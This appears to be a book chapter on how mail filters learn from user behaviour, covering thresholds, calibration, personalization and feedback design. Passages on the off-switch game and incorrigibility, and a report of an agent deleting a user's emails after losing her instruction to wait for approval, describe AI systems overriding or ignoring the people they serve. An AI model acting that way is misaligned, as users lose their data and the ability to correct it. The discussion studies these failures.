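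People can also steer a system together. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, proposes ways for users of music services to coordinate so that the recommender gives emerging artists more exposure. The songs someone chooses as part of such a campaign may reflect the campaign more than her taste in music.

Steering can make some actions more informative and others less. Suppose Ana learns that her filter counts deletions against the sender. She begins to archive school notices, and the share of wanted mail that she deletes falls from 60% to 20%. She also keeps some shop advertisements because she is afraid of losing the shops' receipts, so the share of unwanted mail that she deletes falls from 90% to 70%. The likelihood ratio of a deletion rises from 1.5 to 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. If the filter starts with a 20% probability that a message is unwanted, a deletion should now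 raise it to 47%, rather than 27%. Keeping a message becomes weaker evidence that she wants it, because its likelihood ratio moves closer to 1, from 0.25 to 0.3/0.8, or about 0.38.

A filter that still used the old rates would give too little weight to her deletions and too much to the messages she keeps. Her belief about how the filter works has changed, while her wants and the mail have stayed the same. Her mail program doesn't record that belief. If she later hears that the filter has stopped counting deletions, she may go back to deleting the school's notices, and the rates will change again.

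## When to discard, when to hold and when to ask

A filter can only estimate whether Ana wants a message, but it has to do something with every one. The best choice depends on how likely she is to want the message and how bad each kind of mistake would be for her.

### The discard rule

Let p be the probability that a message is unwanted. Letting an unwanted message through costs Ana one unit, roughly the trouble of deleting an advertisement, and losing a wanted message costs her λ units. The expected costs of the two choices are

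deliver: p

discard: λ(1 − p)

Discarding is cheaper when λ(1 − p) < p, which means

p > λ/(1 + λ)

Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000) applied this rule with three values of λ in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*. They mixed 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists with 481 spam messages one of them had received. The last column of the table divides the cost of having no filter by the cost of using theirs at its best setting, so a figure below 1 would mean the filter did more harm than good.

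| λ | Discard if p exceeds | What happens to a blocked message | Cost without the filter / cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | The sender must send it again to a private address, and the user doesn't mind causing this trouble | 5.66 |
| 9 | 0.9 | The same, but the sender's trouble counts | 3.94 |
| 999 | 0.999 | The filter deletes it | 2.86 |

The filter reached the last figure only when it used exactly 300 words as features and learned from all the training data. Under those conditions it caught about 63% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. Two simpler versions caught more spam, but their results imply that each blocked two legitimate messages. At a penalty of 999 units each, two such errors are over four times as bad as letting through all 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that the filter was not viable if it deleted what it blocked.

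The right value of λ is also hard to know. Fawcett argues that only the user can judge how bad a mistake would be, so a filter should let the user set, at least roughly, how much each kind of mistake counts. The right value also varies between messages to the same user, since Ana would lose far more by missing a notice that the school is closed than by missing its lunch menu.

### What a question is worth

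A filter can also ask. If a question costs Ana a units of time and attention, and she always answers correctly, then asking costs a whatever the value of p. It beats delivering when p is greater than a. It beats discarding when a is less than λ(1 − p). Asking is therefore best when

a < p < 1 − a/λ

With λ = 9 and a = 0.3, the filter should deliver messages scoring below 0.30, discard those above about 0.97 and ask about the rest. Without the option of asking, it would discard everything above 0.90. If a, the penalty for asking, exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.9 here, the filter should never ask.

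People make mistakes when they answer, which narrows the range. Yih, Goodman and Hulten (2006), in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates*, used messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled in 2005 and estimated that very roughly 3% of the labels were wrong. If Ana gets 3% of her answers wrong, the expected cost of asking becomes

a + 0.03(p + λ(1 − p))

With the same λ and a, asking is then best between about 0.46 and 0.96. The lower limit moves much more than the upper one because a wrong answer can cause the loss of a message that Ana probably wants.

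One answer may also settle how to treat many later messages. If it settles ten, including the present one, the filter can weigh a single interruption against the benefit for all ten. With perfect answers, asking is then best for scores between 0.03 and about 0.997. That range includes the flu vaccination notice, which scored 0.20, although asking about that notice alone would not be worth the interruption. Choosing which messages to ask about when questions are limited is a separate problem in feedback design.

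### Acting, asking and waiting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a more general form of this reasoning. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something because of it. It then did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

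Horvitz assigned a value to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. A needless question is usually less annoying than a needless action, but when the user wants help, getting it at once is better than answering a question first. These values produce two thresholds, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting. The thresholds of 0.30 and 0.97 for Ana's mail are a special case in which the action is to discard a message.

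The thresholds should change with the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more disruptive to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should need more confidence before opening one. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the threshold for acting falls. LookOut let users enter their own values or set the two thresholds directly. If a user ignored a question, the program withdrew it after a while.

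Horvitz also recommended doing less when the program is unsure. If LookOut could not find an exact time in a message, it showed the relevant week instead of guessing an appointment. The equivalent for a mail filter is to move a doubtful message out of the inbox without deleting it.

LookOut learned from its user's behavior, so it had a version of Ana's problem. It saved a message as relevant to scheduling if the user opened the calendar within a set time after reading it. If she usually waited until the evening to enter her appointments, LookOut would have learned to treat such messages as unrelated to her calendar. But these mistakes did little harm, since she could still open the calendar herself.

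SpamBayes, an open-source filter first released in September 2002, gives each message one score for spam and another for good mail. If one score is high and the other low, it classifies the message accordingly. If both are high or both are low, it marks the message "unsure" and leaves the decision to the user. This keeps false positives low but leaves the user some messages to sort.

The two scores also distinguish two kinds of doubt that would both appear as 0.5 in a single probability. When both scores are high, the message resembles both spam and good mail, as a school notice about free vaccinations might. The filter has little evidence either way when both are low, which is likely with a new sender. It will probably learn more from the user's answer about the new sender than from one about the school notice.

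### Behaviour as evidence about an unknown goal

So far, asking has been an option that a designer adds to a filter. In an assistance game, the system's goal gives it a reason to ask. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines such a game between a person and a machine. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants. The person knows what that is, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possibility. The machine can do well only by finding out what the person wants, so both benefit when the person teaches it.

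In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. A machine that assumed this was her best choice, and had no other evidence of her preferences, would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the machine infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the machine's.

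Ana does something similar if she archives school notices because she knows that her filter counts deletions. In an assistance game, her adjustment is part of a good joint strategy, and the machine should account for it. The best joint strategy is often hard to compute, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact method for problems where one step can resolve the machine's uncertainty.

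*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a related model to explain why such a machine would accept correction. In the model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to stop it. The robot is trying to do what is best for her but is unsure what that is. If she always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once, because she stops only the actions that would harm her.

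The same comparison works for mail. Suppose that removing an unwanted message is worth 1 unit to Ana, removing a wanted one costs her 9, and the filter is 95% sure that a message is unwanted. To keep the calculation simple, let her attention cost nothing. Then

remove at once: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50

propose and wait: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

Waiting is better by 0.45. If Ana gives the wrong answer one time in ten, waiting is worth 0.81, still more than removing the message at once. But if the filter is 99.9% sure, it estimates that removing the message at once is worth 0.99 and waiting for her fallible answer is worth only about 0.90. A filter that follows this estimate will remove the message without waiting for her answer.

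Whether a machine should defer to a person therefore depends on how uncertain the machine is and how reliable the person is. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a car driving a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also found that making a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants reduces its value to the user, so a designer can't solve the problem by making a filter doubt everything.

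They acknowledge another limitation of their model, which is that the machine can learn what the person wants only from her decision. If it had another source, it might do better by its own estimate to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on what information is available as well as on how accurate the machine's confidence is. A mail filter always has another source, in this case Ana's past deletions, but those may have caused the filter's error.

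### When the model of the user is wrong

Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that these results fail when an off switch matters most. A machine defers because it believes the person's instructions carry information about what is good for her. If a design error gives it a wrong belief about what she values, it can become confident in a harmful action and disregard her instructions.

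In his example, a machine has a 10% chance of containing a sign error that makes it treat one kind of loss as a gain. Independently, there is a 50% chance that a certain action would make the person lose 50 units. When both are true, which happens 5% of the time, the faulty machine takes the action whatever she tells it. She loses 2.5 units on average from this and can never gain more than 2, so the machine is not worth using however she instructs it. Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty machine does not respond to that either.

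A mail filter can go wrong in this way without a sign error. Suppose its model assumes that Ana deletes unwanted messages and keeps wanted ones 99% of the time, with each decision independent of the others. Every deletion then multiplies the odds that the school's mail is unwanted by 99. If she deletes twenty notices and then rescues one, the rescue divides the odds by 99, which cancels only one deletion. She would have to rescue twenty notices before the probability that the school's mail is unwanted fell below a threshold of 0.9. The filter treats her correction as evidence, but under its model of her, one correction has almost no effect.

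In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) proved that when people make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of them does better by acting on the preferences it infers than by always obeying. But they accept that real models will be inaccurate and recommend erring on the side of obedience. In their analysis, a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, and obeys more if the model includes irrelevant factors. A designer who is unsure what matters to people should therefore include more possibilities in the model.

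Milli and colleagues also suggest a warning sign. A robot that estimates preferences by maximum likelihood, a standard method that picks the preferences that best explain the orders so far, should nearly always follow a person's first order. If it would not, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. Similarly, if Ana's first "not spam" for a sender would not change how the filter classifies that sender's mail, a designer should suspect the filter's model of her before suspecting that she clicked by mistake.

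Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed a more general test, in which a robot measures how well any of its hypotheses explains what a person does. In one scenario, a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance from the table. They all explain the push badly, so the robot lowers its confidence and learns little from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) tested an earlier version of the method with people and a real robot arm, and found that it reduced unintended learning.

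This test would probably miss the error in Ana's filter. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may explain someone's behaviour fairly well even when none of its hypotheses matches what the person wants. "Ana doesn't want mail from the school" explains twenty deletions in a row perfectly, so the filter's confidence would not fall. The fit would worsen only if the filter also recorded that she opened the attached forms and filled them in.

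Carey's remedy is a shutdown command that does not depend on the machine's estimates. When he made his example machine obey the command unconditionally, the person could gain 0.9 units on average. The benefit disappeared again if the machine could avoid the situations in which the command worked. For mail, the equivalent is a fixed rule that delivers a sender's messages after the user rescues one, whatever the learned score. The rule has to come last, and it only works on messages that no earlier filter has thrown away.

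### Why a high threshold is not enough

All these rules assume that p is reliable. A filter is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequencies, so that 97% of the messages it scores at 0.97 are unwanted. If only 80% of the messages with that score are unwanted, a filter with λ = 9 and a = 0.3 will still discard them, at an expected loss of 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 units per message. The expected loss would be 0.8 for delivering them and 0.3 for asking.

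Yih and colleagues point out that the cost-based threshold is correct only for a well-calibrated model. Naive Bayes is especially poorly calibrated, so they suggest choosing its threshold by testing it on labeled messages that were not used in training. They also changed the training, for instance by counting each good message several times so that mistakes on good mail mattered more. At the same rate of false positives, their methods reduced missed spam by up to 20% for logistic regression and 40% for naive Bayes.

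Calibration can also change from day to day. Fawcett reported that spam in one mailbox ranged from 32% to 90% of a day's mail. If a message's words multiply the odds that it is spam by 10, its probability of being spam would be about 82% on a day with 32% spam and 99% on a day with 90%. Fawcett concludes that no fixed starting probability is right. A filter that assumed one would be too severe on some days and too lenient on others.

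Preference drift causes a harder problem, because a filter can be well calibrated but predict the wrong thing. A score of 0.99 for the school's notices may be an accurate probability that Ana will delete the next one, but the discard rule should use the probability that the notice is unwanted.

A more cautious threshold only postpones the damage. Suppose a filter starts with a 20% suspicion of the school and multiplies the odds by 1.5 after every deletion, as if each were a separate decision. With λ = 9, it starts discarding the school's mail after nine deletions. With λ = 999, it starts after 21. With λ = 999,999, where losing one notice counts as much as receiving almost a million advertisements, it starts after 38. Since the school writes every week, each of these increases in λ protects Ana's notices for only about three or four more months.

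Asking does more to stop this kind of error, provided the filter acts on the answer. With λ = 9 and a = 0.3, the school's score enters the range for asking after the second deletion and leaves it after the twelfth. The filter therefore has ten chances to ask Ana and learn that she wants the notices. But if she clears twelve old notices at once and the filter counts each deletion separately, the score jumps from 0.20 to 0.97 and skips the range. Limiting how far one session can move a score would prevent the jump.

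### Where to put doubtful mail

The value of λ depends partly on what the filter does with a message. If losing a notice for good costs L, and Ana recovers it with probability r at a cost of c, then the cost of filing it wrongly is

λ = (1 − r)L + rc

The table uses L = 999 and c = 2. The chances of recovery are invented.

| What the filter does | Chance of recovery | λ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
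| Deletes the message | 0% | 999 | 0.999 |
| Puts it in a quarantine that Ana seldom opens | 50% | 500.5 | 0.998 |
| Quarantines it and lists it in a regular digest | 90% | 101.7 | 0.990 |
| Puts it in a lower-priority folder that she reads | 99% | 12.0 | 0.923 |

A quarantine that Ana seldom opens needs almost as high a threshold as deletion. Designers who lower the threshold because users can recover their mail are assuming that those users will check the quarantine. In the table, halving the chance of permanent loss barely changes the threshold, and a threshold close to 0.9 is justified only when the recovery rate is near 99%.

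A digest is a message that lists held mail by sender and subject. It can show Ana a notice she had no reason to look for, and it lets her judge many messages in one sitting. It works only if she reads it and the subject lines are informative. A daily list of 300 items would have the same weakness as a full quarantine.

Androutsopoulos and colleagues considered relying on the sender to resend a blocked message. The filter would return the message with a request to send it again to a private address, and might include a riddle, such as naming the capital of France, to stop automatic replies. A friend would probably manage this, but a school that sends notices through an automated system might never see the request.

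Outlook's Clutter folder and the "Other" tab of its Focused Inbox both keep the message, so a wrong guess usually just means the user sees it later. How much later depends on how often the user checks that folder or tab, and a login code or a notice that the school is closed today can become useless within hours.

Reversible filing can also produce misleading evidence. Mail in a separate folder may go unread simply because it is there. If the filter counts unread mail as a lack of interest, each message it moves makes it more likely to move the next. Ana could recover any of these messages, but the filter would still become more confident in its mistake.

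### An agent that deleted its user's mail

In February 2026 OpenClaw, an AI agent that can manage a person's inbox and calendar, deleted more than 200 of Summer Yue's emails without asking her. Yue directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but it began deleting emails when she connected it to her main one. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

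Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier work to make room for new material. The larger inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval. Preference drift does not appear to have been the cause. These accounts rest largely on Yue's own posts, and nothing in them suggests that the agent had gradually learned the wrong idea of which messages she wanted.

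The case is still relevant to when a system should ask. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue called her reliance on the test a "rookie mistake". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small inbox, but that was little evidence of how it would behave on a large one, where it could lose her instruction to ask. That instruction was also part of the text the agent was processing. If the mail program itself had required Yue's confirmation for each deletion, the agent could not have deleted anything on its own, even after losing the instruction.

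## Ways of collecting feedback that lose less wanted mail

The surest way to keep a filter from misinterpreting Ana's habits is to stop training it on them. Her provider could apply one filter to everybody's mail and ignore her deletions, so her habits would not cause it to filter out the school's emails. But this filter would work badly for her wherever her preferences differ from other people's.

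### One filter for everybody

People often disagree about whether a message is spam. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* cites a 2003 estimate that two thirds of email users were glad to get unsolicited advertising from companies they had already dealt with, while one third considered it spam. A shared filter that judges only the message has to deliver such an advertisement to all of these users or to none.

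Chang, Yih and McCann (2008), in *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, measured this disagreement at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service. Hotmail polled more than 200,000 volunteers, asking each about at most one of their own incoming messages a day. This produced about 2.67 million labeled messages for April and May 2007. Among them the researchers found 41,068 mass mailings (groups of at least five nearly identical messages), which made up 31.7% of the mail. About a quarter of the messages in these mailings came from mailings that between 20% and 80% of recipients called spam. Counting those mailings as gray makes 8.1% of all the mail gray. The figure rises to 21.2% if a single dissenting label makes a mailing gray, but some of those labels were probably mistakes.

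A shared filter can do no better with a mass mailing than follow the majority of its recipients. Chang and colleagues calculated that this would misfile 1.54% of all messages, but their figure looks too low. The mistakes they report add up to exactly 41,068, the number of mailings, so they may have counted mailings instead of messages. The clearly gray mailings contain about 215,000 messages, and giving every copy of a mailing the same label misfiles at least a fifth of those. These mailings alone would therefore produce at least about 43,000 mistakes, or 1.6% of all mail.

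They also tried treating the disagreement as error, by giving every message in a mailing the majority's label. Relabeling the training data this way barely improved the filter. Relabeling the test data made the filter look much better, but only because the test no longer took into account what the minority wanted.

Their own remedy adds one number for each user, an estimate of the share of that user's mail that is spam:

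share = (spam received + P)/(all mail received + 1)

Here P is the share of spam in everybody's mail, which stands in for the user's own share until there is enough evidence. The filter multiplies the odds from the message's text by the odds from the user's share, and divides by the odds for mail in general. Suppose half of all mail is spam and the filter blocks a message when the odds exceed 9 (a probability of 0.9). For a user who calls 80% of his mail spam, the personal odds are 4, so the filter blocks a message when the probability from its text alone exceeds 0.69. For a user who calls 20% of her mail spam, that probability has to exceed 0.97. In effect, each user gets a personal threshold, and the provider has to store very little about anyone.

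The researchers tested this on 1.9 million messages from senders whose earlier mail had received mixed verdicts. When the filter was set to misfile 10% of the good mail, using the personal number raised the share of spam caught from 38.2% to 60.8%. In their summary, the researchers report up to 40% more spam caught when false positives are low, but they don't say there which setting produced that figure. The test conditions were favourable because every user had labeled all the sampled messages used to estimate the personal number. A 10% false positive rate would also be intolerable in a filter that deletes the mail it blocks.

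In a second test, the researchers simulated users who reported only some of the spam that reached them. When users reported a fifth of it, the share of spam caught rose from 37% to 43%. To estimate a user's share of spam without full labels, this version assumes that most of the mail the filter blocked was spam, based on the filter's average precision over all users. If the filter wrongly blocked an unusual amount of Ana's mail, this method would overestimate her share of spam and make the filter stricter with her. The personal number also applies to all her mail at once, so the filter can't use it to treat mail from the school differently from mail from a gym she has left.

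### Gmail's Priority Inbox

Google launched Priority Inbox in 2010 to rank the mail in a user's Gmail account by importance. It learned about particular senders and subjects, and about how strict each user was. *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) describes a system that predicts the probability that a user will act on a message within a certain time of delivery. Actions that indicate importance include opening a message, replying to it and marking it important by hand.

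The system has several hundred features, such as the share of a sender's mail that the recipient reads. It adds two scores and converts the sum into a probability:

score = shared score + personal correction

p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

All users share one set of weights, and each user's personal weights record only how she differs from it. For example, if the shared score for a school notice is −1, most people have a 27% chance of acting on it. A personal correction of +2 raises Ana's chance to 73%. A new user starts with the shared model and needs few labels of her own. When Google improves the shared model, every user benefits at once.

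After the time has passed, the system calculates its error:

- 1 − p if the user acted on the message.
- −p if she had the chance to act but didn't.
- 0 if she had no opportunity to see the message, or if the action fell outside the time allowed.

The last case keeps a holiday from counting as a loss of interest. The system also ignores small errors and adjusts its weights more when it has more confidence in a label. For a message with n features that each have the value 1, every weight changes by

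(size of error − ε)/(n + 1/(2C))

in which ε is the error it ignores and C expresses its confidence. Suppose Ana marks a notice with four features as important after the system gave it a probability of 0.3, and ε is 0.1. With C at 0.05, the probability for an identical notice rises to 0.34. With C at 0.5, it rises to 0.41. Google gave deliberate marks a higher C than ordinary behaviour, and set it higher still for new users so that the system would learn quickly at first.

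This design would probably have worked well for Ana, because she opens the school's notices before deleting them, and opening a message counts in its favour. It would work less well for a login code that she reads in a phone notification without ever opening the message. Aberdeen and colleagues also acknowledge that many people open a lot of mail that interests them but is not important.

Each user also had a personal threshold. People differed enormously in how much mail they wanted marked as important, and the researchers could not infer this from their behavior. The system therefore relied on deliberate marks, and it moved a user's threshold immediately when those marks consistently went in one direction.

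The researchers compared three versions of the system on 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand.

| Version | Error rate on marked mail |
|---|---|
| Shared model only | 45% |
| With personal corrections | 38% |
| With personal corrections and personal thresholds | 31% |

They warn that these marks are a biased sample, because people mostly mark a message when the system has got it wrong. Suppose a system misfiles 200 of 1,000 messages, and users mark a quarter of those but only one in forty of the rest. Users would then mark 50 misfiled messages and 20 correctly filed ones, so the error rate would be 71% among marked mail but 20% overall. The comparison is decent evidence that personal learning helped with the mail people complained about, but the percentages don't measure how often any version misfiled ordinary mail.

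The system correctly predicted whether people would act on a message about 80% of the time. Its accuracy was two or three percentage points higher for active users of Priority Inbox. Aberdeen and colleagues attribute the difference to presentation bias, meaning that the way the program displays a message affects what people do with it. People are more likely to open a message that the program has put at the top, and the system then counts that as a correct prediction.

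The researchers also report that about 2,000 Google employees who used the feature spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues who received similar amounts. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reports that typical users spent 15% less time than other Gmail users. Neither comparison assigned people to the feature at random. Time saved also doesn't show that people saw the mail they wanted, since a system that hid the school's notices would save Ana time too. The employees who used the feature were also more confident about archiving or deleting mail in bulk, which makes each deletion weaker evidence of whether they wanted the message.

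### Separate buttons for separate meanings

Priority Inbox avoids the ambiguity of deletions by relying on other actions. A mail program could instead remove the ambiguity by giving the user separate buttons for "done", "unsubscribe" and "spam". Graham's proposal for two delete buttons was an early version of this. An "unsubscribe" button that blocked the sender for that user alone would give people less reason to report newsletters as spam. It would also block mail from companies that, according to *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail*, keep writing to people who have unsubscribed.

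The benefit depends on how consistently people use the buttons. Suppose Ana, who used to delete 90% of her unwanted mail and 60% of her wanted mail, now presses "done" for two thirds of the wanted messages she would have deleted. She then deletes only 20% of her wanted mail, and the likelihood ratio of a deletion rises from 1.5 to 4.5. A filter that uses the new ratio can learn about unwanted senders faster, but the remaining careless deletions also do more harm. If she keeps deleting the school's notices out of habit, and the filter treats each deletion as a separate decision, it will pass a threshold of 0.9 after three notices instead of nine.

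A user also needs to know what each button does. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo have named some of the actions that affect filtering, but Ana couldn't learn from their statements whether reading a notice and then deleting it makes the next one less likely to arrive.

### When a button does little

Even a clearly labeled button may have little effect. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation tested the buttons that YouTube offers for rejecting recommendations. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* reports that 22,722 volunteers contributed data. They installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video and, according to Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, assigned them at random to groups. For one group the button sent nothing to YouTube, and for each of four others it sent one of YouTube's own forms of feedback.

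Research assistants then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, each consisting of a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later, and judged whether the two were too similar. Engadget gives the share of these unwanted recommendations that each form of feedback prevented:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
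| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Mozilla points out that people might take the two more effective options as specific instructions and the other two as expressions of taste. Even the clearest instruction, "Don't recommend channel", did not always work. About 0.4% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel in the group that sent no feedback, and the instruction reduced this to 0.1%.

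In a statement quoted by 9to5Google, YouTube objected that its controls are not meant to remove whole topics or viewpoints, since this could create echo chambers. This is a reasonable point about the purpose of the controls. Someone who rejects one horror film clearly doesn't want that film, but YouTube still has to guess whether she objects to all horror films. Mozilla's measure counts anything sufficiently similar as unwanted. When Ana rejects the school's lunch menu, a mail filter also has to guess how much similar mail she doesn't want.

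A later test found a much larger effect from "Not interested", the button that had done worst. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) created simulated users. Each watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, then repeatedly used a single method to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage, but had little effect on the recommendations that appear beside a video.

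The two results are compatible. The simulated users pressed the button whenever the topic reappeared on the homepage and did nothing else, while Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and may have watched more of what they had rejected. Mozilla also counted the recommendations beside videos, where both studies found the buttons less effective. The button therefore seems to work when people use it persistently and their other behaviour doesn't contradict it. That is a lot to expect of users, and 44% of the 300 American adults whom Liu and colleagues surveyed did not know that "Not interested" existed.

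An audit of TikTok from May 2026 found similar results. The researchers wanted to check users' complaints that the app forgot what they had marked "Not Interested" (Northeastern Global News, 2026). *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested simulated accounts on cooking, fitness and sports betting. Pressing the button and skipping videos both made a topic appear less, and the button was often more effective. When the accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned more often for those that had only skipped videos, but it also returned for a few that had used the button. These accounts behaved far more simply than people do, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that such results are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

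People also give more feedback when it is convenient. Mozilla's volunteers who could see the added one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, while those who had only YouTube's own menus gave 37. Feedback varied so much between people that this difference was not statistically significant. Among those who had given feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was clearly significant.

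### Asking about selected messages

In active learning, the filter prompts the user to label some messages, rather than relying on the user to notice a mistake and press a button. In *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, Sculley (2007) tested three kinds of filter on two public collections of 92,189 and 37,822 messages. The filters had to decide whether to request a label for each message as soon as they had classified it.

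Sculley compared three rules for deciding when to ask the user about a message, all based on the distance d between the message's score and the boundary between spam and good mail. Under the first rule, the filter asks with probability b/(b + d). Under the second, it asks with probability e^(−γd). Under the third, it always asks when d is below a fixed distance and never when d is above it. The constants b and γ determine how many questions the filter asks. The table shows the chance of a question when b = 0.1, γ = 4 and the fixed distance is 0.75.

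| Distance from the boundary | First rule | Second rule | Third rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 14% | 100% |
| 1 | 9% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 0.03% | 0% |

All three rules did better than requesting labels at random, and some needed only a tenth as many labels to reach the same performance. The rate of requests also fell as the filters improved. In one run with about 3,000 requests, the overall rate was about 3.2% of messages, but for two of the rules it was below 1% by the end. Sculley suggests that each user might need to label only one or two messages a day.

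The second and third rules usually needed fewer labels than the first, but they are riskier for a sender like the school. If the filter wrongly blocks the school's weekly notices at a distance of 2, it requests a label for about one notice in 21 under the first rule, or about one every five months. Under the second rule it requests a label for about one in 3,000, or one every 57 years, and under the third it never requests one. Sculley warns that the third rule can produce a filter that is "never in doubt, but never correct". This did not cause trouble in his tests because his filters tended to make low-confidence mistakes before high-confidence ones. But those filters learned only from the labels they requested, while Ana's also learns from her deletions, so it can become confident without requesting any labels.

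A filter's uncertainty is also a poor way to find gray mail. In the 2007 Microsoft study, looking among the messages that a spam filter was unsure about worked less well than most of the other methods the researchers tried. They suspected that many of these messages were just well-disguised spam. A provider that asks only about uncertain messages may therefore ask many questions about mail that nobody wants. It could instead ask some of them about mass mailings on which its users disagree, because the filter could learn something from Ana's answer that it could not learn from any other user's.

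### Polling users at random

Asking users about messages chosen regardless of how the filter classified them can reveal the filter's confident mistakes. Microsoft's patent *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes this method for spam filters. The system selects messages at random before any filter deletes them or moves them to a junk folder. The user receives a marked copy of each selected message and votes on whether it is good mail or junk. The selection includes suspected spam, so the votes cover mail that the user would otherwise never see. The Hotmail poll that produced the gray mail data worked this way, although it left out mail that the service rejected outright, such as mail from known spammers.

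The patent also explains why other sources of labels are inadequate. People forget that they subscribed to a free mailing list and mark it as junk, and the filter then blocks it indefinitely. A program that learns only from replies and forwarded messages has a biased sample, because people answer only some of the mail they want.

Random polling is excellent for a shared filter and slow for a personal one. Suppose Ana gets 500 messages a month, and her filter blocks 100 of them, including all four of the school's notices. If the program asks about one random message a day, it asks 30 questions a month, and the expected number about the school is

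30 × 4/500 = 0.24

So the program would take about four months, on average, to ask about a notice. If it drew its questions only from blocked mail, it would ask about an average of 30 × 4/100, or 1.2, notices a month. Ana would then find out about the school within a few weeks, but most of her daily questions would be about spam.

Microsoft also had to protect the poll from abuse. A spammer could open an account, send it millions of messages and vote that all of them were good, so the system in the patent limits how many messages it selects for each user. It also compares each person's votes with a filter trained on everyone else's, and may discard the votes of people who often disagree with that filter. This could exclude honest users with unusual preferences. Another check in the patent, asking people about messages whose correct label is already known, seems safer. If these messages are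 obvious spam, a wrong answer is a sign of carelessness or dishonesty more than of taste.

Polls can also mislead because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) describes how TikTok corrects its user surveys for this difference and for covering only videos that the app has shown people. After TikTok began using the corrected model, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These modest improvements concern unwanted videos that people saw, so they don't show whether people missed fewer of the videos they wanted.

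### Reasons that the user can correct

A label shows that the filter made a mistake but not why. In December 2010, Gmail began showing short explanations in Priority Inbox, for example that a message was important mainly because of the people in the conversation. A filter could also let the user change the reasons. In an earlier example, 40 wrongly labeled school notices led Ana's filter to treat "pupils" as a sign of unwanted mail and give the flu notice a score of 0.91. If she could see this and remove the word from the calculation, the score would fall to 0.70 and the notice would return to her inbox.

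In 2008, Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues tested this idea in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. They gave students a program that sorted email from Enron into five folders and showed the ten words that had most influenced each choice. The students had up to 40 minutes to move messages, add or remove words, and give words more weight. The researchers had usable records from 30 students and tested each student's version of the program on 1,051 other messages.

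For 60% of the students, the version that used their changes to words was more accurate than one that learned only from the folders they chose. But the results ranged from an improvement of 45% to a loss of 47%. The students who took more time over each message tended to do better. The results varied partly because the program had started with only 50 examples, so one more could change how it classified almost a whole folder. The students were also sorting strangers' mail, and only 64% of their choices matched those of the original owners. Ana would know her own mail much better, and a filter with thousands of examples should be steadier.

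The students' complaints suggest what such a feature needs. Twelve of the 43 were disturbed when a small change to one word moved many messages, and sixteen complained that the program responded too little to their feedback. Seven wanted a way to make it unlearn something. The program did have an undo button, and students were more likely to use it when a change had moved many messages to the wrong folders. A mail filter could go further and, before the user confirms a change, show which past messages it would affect.

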